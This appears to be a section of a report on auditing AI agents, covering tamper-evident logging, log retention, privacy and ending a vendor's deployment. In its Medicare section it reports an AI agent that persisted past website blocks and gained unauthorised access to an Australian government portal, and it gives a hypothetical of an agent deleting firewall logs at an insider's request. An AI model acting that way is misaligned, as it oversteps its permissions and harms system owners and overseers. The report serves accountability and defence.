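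An attribution gap exists when an agent's actions can't be traced to a human sponsor. The gap is easy to overlook because each call has a valid credential and passes every formal check. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The figure may not hold for companies in general, but it suggests that the problem is common.

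### Keeping the agent away from its own log

An agent that can alter its log can remove the evidence of a mistake or an attack, even without intending to. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an update agent deletes the firewall logs at an insider's request.

Firewall logs record network connections, so the deletion could hide whatever the insider had done earlier, possibly without using the agent. If the agent's log was on the same disk, an investigator might not learn that the agent made the deletion. The update agent needs write access to the folders where patches go but not to the logs, and the directorate advises isolating agents in areas where they can't write to logs.

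The support company can have the software around the model write each entry and send it immediately to a separate log service. The software's credential should let it add entries but not change, delete or read them. The log service should stamp each entry with its arrival time and the sender's identity, so that a compromised program can't easily add entries in another program's name. The agent shouldn't be able to turn logging off or change what gets logged. Surapani and colleagues report that a NIST concept paper on agent identity calls for logs that resist tampering by the agents.

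Append-only storage accepts new entries but prevents old ones from being changed or deleted, which protects the log from the agent and from most employees. But whoever administers the storage may be able to switch off the protection or replace the whole log. If the vendor runs the log service, the company has to trust the vendor not to do this, even when the vendor's own mistake is under investigation.

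### Detecting a changed entry

Hash chaining makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and changing the data changes the fingerprint. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it.

A toy version is simple enough to work out by hand. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last three digits:

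$$h_n = (7 \times h_{n-1} + x_n) \bmod 1000$$

Here *h* is a fingerprint, *x* is the number in the entry, and the chain starts from 0. Suppose the agent handles ticket 5102 but attaches invoice 917, which belongs to somebody else. Later, someone changes the invoice number in the log to 884.

| Entry | Original content | Original fingerprint | Content after the change | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
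| 1 | Opened ticket 5102 | 102 | Opened ticket 5102 | 102 |
| 2 | Emailed invoice 917 | 631 | Emailed invoice 884 | 598 |
| 3 | Closed ticket 5102 | 519 | Closed ticket 5102 | 288 |

If the culprit changes only the invoice number, anyone who recalculates the fingerprint of entry 2 gets 598, which doesn't match the stored 631. If the culprit also replaces 631 with 598, the stored fingerprint of entry 3 no longer matches, because 519 was calculated from 631. The check shows that somebody changed the log but can't recover the original invoice number, so the company also needs a backup.

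The toy rule is easy to defeat, because invoice 1917 would give the same result as invoice 917. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs and uses every character of an entry to compute the fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

Even a strong hash doesn't stop the keeper of the log from rebuilding the chain. If the vendor changes entry 2 and recalculates everything after it, the fingerprints become 102, 598 and 288, and every check succeeds. Deleting entry 3 also leaves a valid but shorter chain. The company can detect either change only if it has a copy of the original final fingerprint, 519, where the vendor can't alter it. Digitally signing each entry wouldn't replace that copy, because the vendor could sign the new entries with the same key.

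Surapani and colleagues suggest anchoring the chain in a public transparency log or a ledger. For a company of this size, an hourly message to an account outside the vendor's control would be enough. The agent makes about 67 calls an hour on average, and the vendor could still rewrite the records of those calls before the next message. The company might therefore also require an immediate copy after any refund.

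A chain also can't reveal an action that nobody logged. Comparing counts can catch some of these gaps. If the mail system sent 403 replies yesterday and the enforcement point allowed 400, three emails need an explanation. Wang and colleagues say completeness is hard to measure because missing entries are, by definition, not in the record, and they suggest running a system alongside a reference version that records everything. The support company could more simply put 50 known actions through a test copy of the agent and check that all 50 appear in the log.

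Products for tracing agents seem to offer little of this protection so far. Wang and colleagues distinguish between records that are merely logged, tamper-evident, and attested. They found no reports of tamper-evidence, signing or attestation in the descriptions of tracing systems they reviewed. They consider an ordinary log adequate for debugging, when its readers also produced it, but not for an audit by an outsider.

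Tamper protection doesn't show whether an entry was accurate when it was written. Similarly, Surapani and colleagues point out that a signed approval can prove whose key approved a task, but not that the person understood and wanted the particular email or payment that followed.

### Passwords and personal data in the log

A log detailed enough to reconstruct every action may contain customers' messages, their invoices and any passwords they have pasted into tickets. If the support company logs the full text of its tickets, a thief can steal those passwords from the log as well as from the tickets. The log may also be less closely guarded, because engineers often use logs to find faults. According to a report cited in Bot Mutiny, an attack on a supplier to Warp, which makes a development tool with AI agents, exposed agent logs, and Warp's chief executive estimated that about 1% of users might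 be affected.

Access tokens, passwords and full card numbers do not belong in the log. A token's reference number is enough to identify which one the agent used. Similarly, the main entry for the email on ticket 5102 needs the invoice number but not the invoice. Software can also search messages for passwords and card numbers and remove them, although it will miss some, such as a password in the middle of an ordinary sentence. Redaction has to happen before the software calculates an entry's fingerprint, because changing the text later would break the chain.

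Removing too much makes the log useless. If the company removes every email address, the investigator in March can't tell where the invoice went. A customer number may not be enough either, because the customer may have changed her email address since December.

Separate storage deals with this better. The main log holds the fields in the table, while the message text, the exact address and the documents the model read go into a second store, which has its own encryption key and is open to far fewer people. Most employees can then follow the sequence of actions without opening a customer's correspondence. The system should also log each time someone opens the second store.

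Wang and colleagues observe that privacy can conflict with tamper protection, because removing sensitive material may remove what a checker needs to examine. They suggest protecting only the structure of a record, which might be enough to detect deleted or reordered entries without exposing their contents. Another solution is to put a fingerprint of the message text in the main log and the text itself in the restricted store. The company can then delete the text when it no longer needs it without invalidating the chain.

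Short, predictable data can be worked out from its fingerprint. Someone who has the fingerprint of a phone number, for example, could calculate the fingerprints of possible phone numbers until one matched. To prevent this, the software should add a long random value to the data before calculating the fingerprint, keep that value in the restricted store, and delete it along with the data.

The volume of data is another reason to use the two-part arrangement. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs in which useful signals are hard to find. If each entry takes 2 kilobytes, a year of the support agent's calls fills about 1.2 gigabytes. Saving 100 kilobytes of conversation with every call would bring the total to nearly 60 gigabytes. Surapani and colleagues mention keeping full detail for high-risk actions and a summary for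 the rest. The support company can store the basic fields for every call, and could keep the full text only for emails, refunds and refused calls.

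## Deciding who keeps the logs and for how long

A log can help an investigation only if it still exists when someone discovers the problem. The support company's customer complained in March about an email from December, so a log kept for only 60 days would have been no use to her. Security incidents can take just as long to discover, and the people affected may depend on someone else to tell them.

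### The Medicare portal case

Anthony Albanese explained in *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) that on 18 June 2026, OpenAI researchers had an internal model look into public spending on medicine. The agent kept trying after websites blocked it. It gained unauthorised access to a public statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, where it reached public and non-public files and wrote to the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. In September, the government also believed no personal information was involved, but it was still investigating.

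OpenAI learned only in August that its agent had accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) cites a spokesperson who said the company was reviewing "misaligned model activity" at the time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) says OpenAI dated the discovery to mid-August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that documents tabled in the Australian parliament show OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company could find the access because it still had records from June.

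OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. That was 83 days after the access in either country's time. Press reports said 84 days, a figure that counts from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. An investigator who mixed dates this way could search the wrong day's log.

The next table applies four common retention periods to the case. They are illustrations, not the settings that OpenAI or the agency used.

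| Event, in Australian time | Days after the access | 30-day log | 90-day log | 180-day log | 365-day log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has documented the access (12 August) | 54 | Deleted | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The email reaches Services Australia (10 September) | 83 | Deleted | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Services Australia alerts the national cyber security centre (15 September) | 88 | Deleted | Kept | Kept | Kept |
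| Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details (22 September) | 95 | Deleted | Deleted | Kept | Kept |

With a 30-day log, the agency would have had no entries of its own for the access and would have had to rely on OpenAI's account. A 90-day log would have lasted until 17 September, a week after the email arrived, so staff would have lost the entries if they had waited to speak to OpenAI before copying them. A 180-day log would last until 16 December, and a 365-day log until the following June.

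Even complete records at OpenAI would not replace the portal's own log of the requests it received. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists three bodies besides Services Australia whose websites or systems were involved, including the Victorian Department of Health. All four would have had to search their own logs.

Twenty-nine of the 83 days passed after OpenAI had documented the incident. Bot Mutiny reports that the company wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Waiting for a full account uses up the other side's retention period. If the support company discovers that its agent has been sending strange requests to somebody's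 website, it should tell the owner the dates straight away so that the owner can save the logs.

The Australian government later accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days but would not have affected the 54 days before them, when nobody had noticed the incident.

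### How long providers keep records by default

If an operator doesn't choose a retention period, its suppliers' defaults apply. The periods below come from the four companies' documentation as of late 2025.

| Service | Record | Default period | Other periods available |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models | Prompts and outputs kept to detect abuse | Up to 30 days | None at all, for customers that OpenAI approves |
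| Anthropic's API | Prompts and outputs | Deleted within 30 days | None at all, by agreement; up to two years for content flagged as breaking its usage rules |
| Microsoft Purview Audit, which covers Microsoft 365 and its Copilot assistant | Who did what, when, and to which file | 180 days | One year or ten years, with further licences |
| Google Workspace | Most administrator and user activity logs | Six months | Longer, if the customer exports them |

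Suppliers change their log retention periods. Microsoft's standard period, for example, was 90 days until October 2023. The company should therefore record each setting with the date somebody checked it, and check again when a contract renews.

The table includes two kinds of record, metadata and content. Metadata records the time of an action, the account, the tool, the file and whether the call succeeded. Content is the text itself, including the customer's message, the prompt that the vendor's software assembled, the arguments of each tool call and the model's reply. An investigator can use metadata to establish that the agent emailed invoice 884 at 14:22, but usually needs the content to find out why it chose that invoice.

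Products often store audit logs and the text of conversations separately and delete them at different times. Microsoft's audit entry for a Copilot conversation identifies the user and the files that Copilot opened, but not the text of the prompt and answer, which is stored in a hidden part of the user's mailbox under a separate retention policy. An administrator who extends the audit log to a year may still find that the conversation has been deleted. In Google Workspace, Gemini app conversations are kept for 18 months by default, while most activity logs are kept for six months. After a year, an investigator might be able to read what an employee asked Gemini but not see what else happened in the account that day.

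The prompts that OpenAI and Anthropic keep for 30 days are of limited use to an operator. The providers keep them mainly to detect misuse of their models, and a customer can't count on getting a copy for its own investigation. The support company doesn't deal with the provider directly, because its vendor is the provider's customer. The provider's copy would also contain only what the vendor sent to the model and what the model returned.

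Detailed log entries can also be deleted much sooner than the advertised retention period suggests. GitHub's audit log for businesses keeps most events for 180 days but keeps Git events, such as copying a repository, for only seven. In the Salesloft case, the intrusion into the company's code repositories began about five months before the August thefts. A company relying on GitHub's own log in August would have had no Git events from the start of such an intrusion, though it would still have had other entries from that time.

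Some products leave retention to the customer. Amazon's Bedrock, which gives companies access to models from several developers, does not log the text of model calls unless the customer turns logging on. The logs then go to the customer's own storage. Amazon's CloudWatch service, one of the storage options, keeps them indefinitely unless the customer sets an expiry. A team can therefore end up with no logged text, or with every user's messages kept forever, without anyone having decided to. Open-source tracing software raises the same problem, because whoever installs it also has to set up deletion.

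### Legal minimums

No general law requires every company with an AI agent to keep the agent's logs for a set period. The duties depend on what the agent does and who uses it.

The EU's AI Act has the most direct rules on keeping logs, but they cover only high-risk systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help decide who gets public benefits.

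- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, to keep those logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work.

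These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment. For AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, the date is 2 August 2028.

A 180-day default falls just short of the six-month minimum, because six calendar months always last at least 181 days. Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's control. If a vendor keeps all the logs, the vendor has to retain them as provider, but the deployer may have nothing to retain and no automatic right to the vendor's copy. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how a deployer can collect and store the logs. To get them, the deployer still has to use that mechanism or put access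 to the logs in its contract.

The support agent, which answers questions and sends invoices, would not normally be high-risk. If the company later had it rank job applications sent to the same address, that part of its work would probably come under the Act.

Financial rules set much longer periods. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, to keep business communications for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place, and some other records for six. The rule depends on a record's subject rather than its author, so it covers an email to a client about a trade even if an agent wrote it. It is less clear whether the rule covers logs of the agent's internal tool calls, and a firm would need legal advice before deleting them.

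Since 2021, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-21-31 has required US federal agencies to keep most categories of log for 12 months in active storage, where staff can search them quickly, and for a further 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper and slower. The memorandum followed the SolarWinds intrusion, in which attackers were inside agencies' networks for months before anyone noticed. It doesn't bind private companies, but a company that runs systems for an agency may have similar terms in its contract.

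Most organisations have no set retention period to copy. NIST's security control on retaining audit records, AU-11, leaves the period for each organisation to fill in. The period has to be consistent with the organisation's records policy, support investigations after an incident and meet any legal requirements. NIST's guidance adds that an organisation should keep records until it no longer needs them for administrative, legal, audit or other operational purposes. A separate enhancement covers whether anyone can still read the old records, which matters if only a former vendor's software can open them.

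A vendor can therefore comply with AU-11 and still delete its logs after two weeks, as long as it has chosen and justified that period. If the vendor says only that it follows NIST, the support company has to ask how long the vendor will keep the records.

### Reasons to delete

The main reasons to delete logs are that they contain other people's information and that someone could steal or demand them. Storage alone wouldn't stop the company from keeping everything, since ten years of the support agent's basic log entries would fit on a cheap memory stick.

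Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The regulation gives no number of days, so the organisation has to state a purpose and justify the period it chooses. The chance that a customer's letters might be useful one day is a poor reason to keep them for five years. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data. It may refuse where it needs the data to meet a legal duty or deal with a legal claim, but only for the data it needs for that reason. For example, a duty to keep a record of a refund doesn't justify keeping a message about the customer's illness from the same ticket.

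The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. A company can usually satisfy both the Act and data protection law by keeping metadata with customer numbers for a long time and the text for a short time.

Zero-retention contracts remove a different copy, the model provider's. The provider processes each prompt and doesn't store it afterwards, apart from exceptions in the contract. That protects customers if someone breaks into the provider's systems, but it also means the provider can't help reconstruct an incident, so the operator's own log is the only place the text might survive. The contract covers only the provider, so the support company's vendor could buy zero retention from OpenAI and still keep every conversation on its own servers for years. A buyer offered "zero retention" should ask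 which company's servers it covers.

The longer an organization keeps its logs, the more harm a thief can do with them. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that was open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

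The support company can estimate its own exposure. With 400 tickets a day, a password in one of every thousand, and no successful redaction, the restricted store of message text would contain this many:

| Retention of message text | Tickets in the store | Passwords in the store |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12,000 | 12 |
| 90 days | 36,000 | 36 |
| 180 days | 72,000 | 72 |
| 365 days | 146,000 | 146 |

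Redaction would lower the numbers in every row, but the store would still hold 12 times as much after a year as after a month. Many of the older passwords would no longer work, but the customers' letters, addresses and complaints would still be just as private.

### When a court stops the deletion

A court can override a company's deletion schedule. In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The newspaper later argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations could contain evidence, such as answers that reproduced its articles. At the time, OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it.

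On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output data that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its promises to users and with privacy law, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The order covered the free and ordinary paid versions of ChatGPT, and business customers who used the API on standard terms. OpenAI therefore had to keep those business customers' data beyond the 30-day limit in its documentation. The order did not cover the enterprise and university versions of ChatGPT, or API customers with zero-retention agreements.

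The general duty to preserve data ended after about four and a half months. In October 2025, the court approved an agreement that let OpenAI resume its normal deletion as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, with access limited to a small legal and security team, and to keep preserving data from certain accounts that the news publishers had identified. So even after the order ended, a user who had deleted a conversation in June 2025 could not assume it was gone.

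The order did not affect zero-retention customers because it only stopped OpenAI from deleting data and did not require it to record data it had never stored. This is a strong argument for collecting text only when there is a use for it, since a company can't be sure of deleting it on time. Courts can also require a company to hand over what it keeps. In November 2025 the same magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

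The support company could also face a preservation order, or have a duty to preserve evidence without one. In US courts, that duty begins once a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be when an angry customer's lawyer writes to it. The company needs to be able to suspend deletion for particular records, which is usually called a legal hold. If its software can only switch deletion on or off for everything, a dispute over one invoice would force it to keep all 20,000 customers' messages.

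### Choosing a period for each kind of record

A single period for all logs will be too short for some records and too long for others. For each class of record, the company can start from

$$T = \max(L,\; D + R)$$

Here *T* is the retention period and *L* is the longest minimum set by any applicable law or contract. *D* is how long it may take to discover a problem that the record would help to explain, and *R* is how long staff then need to find and copy the record. In the Medicare case, *D* was 83 days for Services Australia. Its staff took another 12 days to contact OpenAI, so a log kept for only 83 days, with no allowance for *R*, would have been deleted before then.

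The company can estimate *D* from its past complaints. Suppose that of its last 200 complaints about wrong emails and tickets, 150 arrived within 30 days of the mistake, 180 within 90 days, 196 within 180 days, and all 200 within a year. A 30-day log would still have held the relevant entries on the day of the complaint in 75% of cases, a 90-day log in 90%, and a 180-day log in 98%.

These percentages will be too optimistic for two reasons. Complaints come from people who noticed something, but a thief with a stolen token tries not to be noticed, so security incidents probably take longer to surface. Also, if the company has always deleted its logs after 90 days, staff will have been unable to confirm many of the older problems and may have left them out of the history. It makes sense to add cases from other organisations and round upwards.

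For each class, someone should also write down why the company needs the record for that long and whether data protection law or a customer's contract sets a shorter limit. If a limit is shorter than *T*, the company can often keep less in the record, such as a message's fingerprint without its text, instead of deleting it entirely.

For the support agent, with the proposed refund tool, the periods might come out like this:

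| Record | *D* | *R* | *L* | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main log, with a short entry for every call | 365 days | 30 days | 12 months if card-industry rules apply | 395 days, or about 13 months |
| Text of emails and refused calls, and what the model read before them | 90 days | 30 days | None | 120 days |
| Refunds: amount, approver and the payment refunded | 365 days | 30 days | As for the company's accounts, say 7 years | 7 years |
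| Credentials: who granted them, what they covered and when they ended | 365 days after the credential ends | 30 days | None | 395 days after the credential ends |
| Engineers' debugging traces | 10 days | 4 days | None | 14 days |

The company keeps the main log for the longest discovery time it has seen, because the entries are small and reveal little. The 12 months in that row come from PCI DSS, the security standard that card companies impose on businesses handling card data. PCI DSS also requires the latest three months to be immediately available, and it would apply if the refund tool worked with card numbers. The 13 months would also exceed the AI Act's minimum if the agent ever took on high-risk work.

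The company deliberately keeps message text for only 120 days, which leaves less time to discover a problem. Those 120 days would have covered the Medicare interval with 37 days to spare, and the early March complaint about an email sent on 1 December. Some of the 20 complaints in the sample that took more than 90 days would arrive after the text had been deleted. Staff could still use the main log to see which invoice the agent sent, to whom, and under which rule, but they might never find out why the model chose that invoice. The shorter period means the store holds 48,000 tickets instead of 158,000.

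The retention period for a credential's records starts when the credential ends, because a grant can stay active for years. An administrator who finds a 2024 token still working in 2026 will want to look up where it came from. If the period started on the day of the grant, the company could delete the record of the token's origin while the token still worked.

The support company can't rely on these periods if the vendor holds the only copy of the logs. If the vendor's platform deletes logs after 30 days, the company should receive new entries every day and store them itself, along with the logs from its own mail system and file store. If a transfer fails, the company has 30 days to notice and repair it before the vendor deletes the entries, so it should set an alert for any day on which no entries arrive. The contract with the vendor should cover what happens to the vendor's remaining copies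 when the contract ends.

The company should also check that deletion works as intended. If it deletes text after 120 days but keeps backups for 90 days, a copy can remain in a backup until day 210. The company should either include those extra days in the retention period it promises customers or keep backups for less time. Every three months, an employee could check that one message due for deletion is gone and that one main-log entry that should have been kept is still there. The employee could also place a test ticket under legal hold and confirm that it remains after its deletion date while other tickets from the same time are deleted.

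## Ending a vendor's deployment

Suppose the support company decides in early 2027 to replace its vendor. The vendor runs the agent, holds credentials for the company's systems and may have the only copy of some logs. The company needs to export its records, revoke the vendor's access and have the vendor delete what remains. Doing this in the wrong order can destroy records or leave work half done.

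### The order of an exit

1. Freeze changes. The vendor stops altering the model, the agent's instructions, its tools and its rules, and pauses routine deletion of the company's logs. Otherwise old entries could disappear while staff are still checking whether they have them.
2. Export the logs and check them. The vendor still has a paying customer at this point, and still has employees who know the system. If a month is missing, the vendor can produce the file again.
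3. Stop new tasks. New tickets go to employees, while the agent finishes its current jobs or stops at a safe point. If the company revoked the credentials first, the agent might pay a refund and then lose access before noting it on the ticket, and an employee could pay it again.
4. Revoke the credentials at the services that issued them.
5. Confirm that calls fail, using a harmless request with each old credential.
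6. Transfer unfinished work. By now the agent can't act, so it and an employee won't both answer the same customer.
7. Have the vendor delete its copies and certify that it has done so. This comes last because the vendor's copy is the only backup if the company's export turns out to be faulty.

The agent keeps working while staff check the first export. If the check takes two weeks, the agent makes another 22,400 calls, so the company needs a second, smaller export after step 3. The company's login to the vendor's platform should stay open until staff have checked that export too.

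Revoking credentials stops the vendor from fetching data, but the company's systems may still send it. If the support mailbox forwards a copy of every message to the vendor, the vendor will keep receiving messages from 400 customers a day. An administrator should remove forwarding rules and automatic notifications to the vendor in step 4.

Steps 3 to 6 should be finished within hours, because customers are waiting. For each unfinished ticket, the employee who takes over needs to know what the customer asked for, what the agent has already done and what it promised. Any refund still awaiting approval needs a new request, because an approval meant for the old agent shouldn't carry over to its replacement.

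If the company suspects that someone has stolen the vendor's credentials, it should revoke them first. Half-finished jobs are a much smaller problem than a thief who can still read invoices, and staff can find those jobs later by comparing the ticket system with the mail and payment records. When it revokes the credentials, the company should also tell the vendor in writing to preserve its logs. An intruder may have altered the vendor's export, so the company should treat it with more suspicion than usual and compare it with the company's own logs and any fingerprints it keeps outside the vendor's control.

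### Australia's rules for retiring an AI system

Australian government agencies have a published procedure to follow. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) ends with three statements on decommissioning:

- Statement 40 requires a plan. The agency defines which components it will shut down or reuse and why, works out what depends on them, and tells employees, partners and users in advance.
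- Statement 41 covers the shutdown. The agency must keep any records related to the system that it needs to demonstrate compliance and answer later audits and inquiries. It must also disable the computing resources, then wipe or repurpose them, leaving no data on cloud services.
- Statement 42 requires final documentation, including a report on the process and on the decisions and lessons that came out of it.

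In June 2026, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum for agents. In its introduction, the agency warns that slow decommissioning can lead to lingering access and unintended agent activity. The addendum therefore adds to Statement 41 that agencies must shut down each agent's processes, deal with its data and memory, and see that the tools, logs and resources unique to it are "properly removed or repurposed".

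Removing an agent's logs seems to conflict with keeping records for later inquiries. The addendum says all the existing criteria still apply, so the sensible reading is that an agency copies the records it must keep to a separate archive before clearing the agent's own storage. An administrator who worked only from the addendum's short list could easily delete the logs before copying them.

The decommissioning statements don't explicitly mention credentials, although the addendum is meant to prevent lingering access, among other dangers. An operator who uses the standard should add steps 4 and 5 above.

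### When the date is somebody else's choice

A planned exit works only if the vendor and the operator both have time. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). An operator whose agent depended on one of those models would have had to switch models or stop the agent, whatever its contract said about notice.

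Later that month, parts of the US National Security Agency reportedly lost access to Mythos 5 amid a dispute over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026). A Pentagon official said in September that the designation still applied, although the commerce secretary had indicated that Anthropic and the president were "in tune" (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). The withdrawal did not extend to the whole government. An October deal offers federal agencies 40% off their usage of Claude models (FedScoop, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026).

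These withdrawals of an AI vendor were well publicised, but there seems to be no public account of whether the affected offices exported their prompts and logs, who kept them, or how anyone confirmed that old credentials had stopped working. The agencies may have handled all of this well, but other operators can't learn from it without such an account.

A sudden withdrawal can also make a complete log less useful, because nobody can replay a job to find the cause of a mistake once the model is gone. If the support company already copies the vendor's logs every day, it loses at most about a day's entries.

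### What remains after the vendor has gone

The next table assumes that the company has made no such copies and that the vendor runs the enforcement point.

| Record | Who holds it | Does it survive the exit by default? | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket history | The company, in its ticket system | Yes | What changed on the ticket, and when? |
| Mail-server records | The company or its mail host | Yes, until the retention period ends | Did the email go out, and to which address? |
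| Enforcement decisions | The vendor | No | Did a rule allow the action, and which one? |
| Prompts and tool traces | The vendor; the model provider may briefly hold part | No | What had the model read before it chose that invoice? |
| Approvals | The vendor, if staff approved actions in its application | No, unless the company's own login system also recorded them | Who agreed to the refund, and what did they see? |
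| The vendor's staff access logs | The vendor | No | Did anyone at the vendor open customers' messages? |

With only the first two records, the company can tell that an email went to the wrong customer on 1 December, but not whether the model chose badly, the rule was wrong or one of the vendor's engineers sent it by hand. It would then struggle to judge whether the new vendor's agent could make the same mistake.

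Approval records are easy to overlook because the employees who gave the approvals still work for the company. An employee may remember approving a refund, but is unlikely to remember the exact amount and card eight months later. The company has its own record if its authorization server obtained the approval, but if the employee clicked a button in the vendor's application, the company loses the record when the deployment ends.

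The logs may not contain everything the model was given, and an export at the end of a contract can't recover what the software didn't save at the time. The Digital Transformation Agency explains that an agent's state, which can include its instructions, pending tool calls and results, is temporary and clears when a task ends. In its addendum, it therefore tells agencies to capture the information that record keeping requires, including prompts that agents write and the inputs and outputs throughout a workflow.

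### Testing an export

An export can contain every entry and still be useless. Suppose the vendor's file describes the email on ticket 5102 like this:

```
01/12/2026 15:22 | a17 | T3 | 5102 | 884 | OK | p6 | default
```

An investigator who opens the file a year later will have trouble interpreting the entry. The date could mean 1 December or 12 January. The company's mail server recorded the message at 14:22 UTC, so the vendor's clock was probably set to another time zone, but the file doesn't specify which. "T3" is presumably the reply tool. "OK" might mean that a rule allowed the call or that the mail system accepted the message. "p6" refers to a rule whose text isn't in the file, and "default" refers to whichever model the vendor was using that day. The entry has no run number or message number, so the investigator can't reliably match it to the mail log.

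The vendor's engineers could clear this up in a few minutes, but after the contract ends they may have no duty to reply, and the one who designed the file may have left.

The best test is to reconstruct a past action from the export alone. The company should do this before step 3, while the vendor still has to help:

1. Give the export to an employee who has never used the vendor's platform and has no login to it.
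2. Ask her to explain the email on ticket 5102: who asked for it, which agent acted, what the model had read, which rule allowed the email, which model version was running, and what the result was.
3. Write down everything she has to guess or ask about. The vendor adds the answers to the export as a description of its fields, along with the text of each version of the rules.
4. Compare her account with the company's own mail and ticket logs, which she has not seen. If the export gives a different recipient, the company has found a more serious problem than a missing label.

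Besides an ordinary email, she should try a refused call, a refund that needed approval, and an action from before the last model change, because each depends on different records.

Counting entries can reveal larger gaps. At 1,600 calls a day, a year's export should contain about 584,000 entries. If it has 539,200, the missing 44,800 equal 28 days of calls, so the first thing to check is whether the export includes February.

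### What EU law gives a departing customer

If the support company is in the European Union, the Data Act gives it a right to leave its vendor. The Act, published on EUR-Lex, covers "data processing services", which are essentially cloud services. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) confirms that these include software used over the internet if it meets the Act's definition, as a typical hosted agent probably does. Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from some of the switching rules, but their vendors must still export data in a usable format. Versions supplied only for testing and for a limited time are exempt from all the switching rules, so a company running a pilot can't rely on those rules.

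The contract has to set out the customer's rights in writing. Suppose the company gives notice on 1 March 2027, and the vendor uses the longest periods that the Act normally allows:

| Stage | Limit in the Act | Latest date in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | At most two months | 1 May |
| Transition, during which the service continues and the vendor assists | At most 30 days | 31 May |
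| Retrieval period, during which the customer can still collect its data | At least 30 days | 30 June, unless the contract gives longer |
| Erasure of the customer's data | After the retrieval period, if the switch succeeded | After 30 June |

If a 30-day transition is technically unfeasible, the vendor must say why within 14 working days of the request, and can take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate. From 12 January 2027, vendors can't charge for the switch itself. Until then, they can charge no more than their direct costs.

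The retrieval period helps only with data that still exists. If the vendor deletes tool traces after 30 days and the agent stops on 31 May, almost none will be left to retrieve by 30 June. The switching rules don't expressly require a vendor to pause routine deletion, so the freeze in step 1 has to include that pause.

The rules don't mention logs, so the company has to work out whether they count as exportable data. The Act defines exportable data as including, at a minimum, input and output data and the metadata that the customer's use of the service generates, directly or indirectly. Messages from the company's own customers and the agent's replies clearly fit. Records of tool calls probably do too, since they exist only because the company used the service.

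The case for exporting enforcement decisions is similar, but the vendor might withhold the text of its own rules or its instructions to the model as trade secrets. The company's own settings and access rights are in a separate category, "digital assets", which the company can take with it if it has a right to use them. The case for exporting staff access logs is the weakest, because they record what the vendor's employees did and the Act's recitals exclude security data whose export would expose the provider to cybersecurity vulnerabilities. A vendor could dispute parts of this reading.

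The company can find out its vendor's position before a dispute arises, because the contract must list exhaustively the categories of data that the customer can take and the internal categories that the vendor will keep. If tool calls and enforcement decisions appear in neither list, the company should ask about them before signing. The law firm Michalsons recommends asking about 18 months before leaving whether the vendor will support a full switch to another provider or only hand over a file, because a vendor that has already received notice is more likely to send a price quotation than a useful answer.

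The vendor also doesn't have to make the old records work elsewhere or, according to the Commission's FAQ, help rebuild the service in the next vendor's system. The rules may change. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) describes cloud switching as a central dispute in the Digital Omnibus negotiations. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, the Council's text would give smaller providers some protection for existing contracts. That text was still under negotiation in July 2026.

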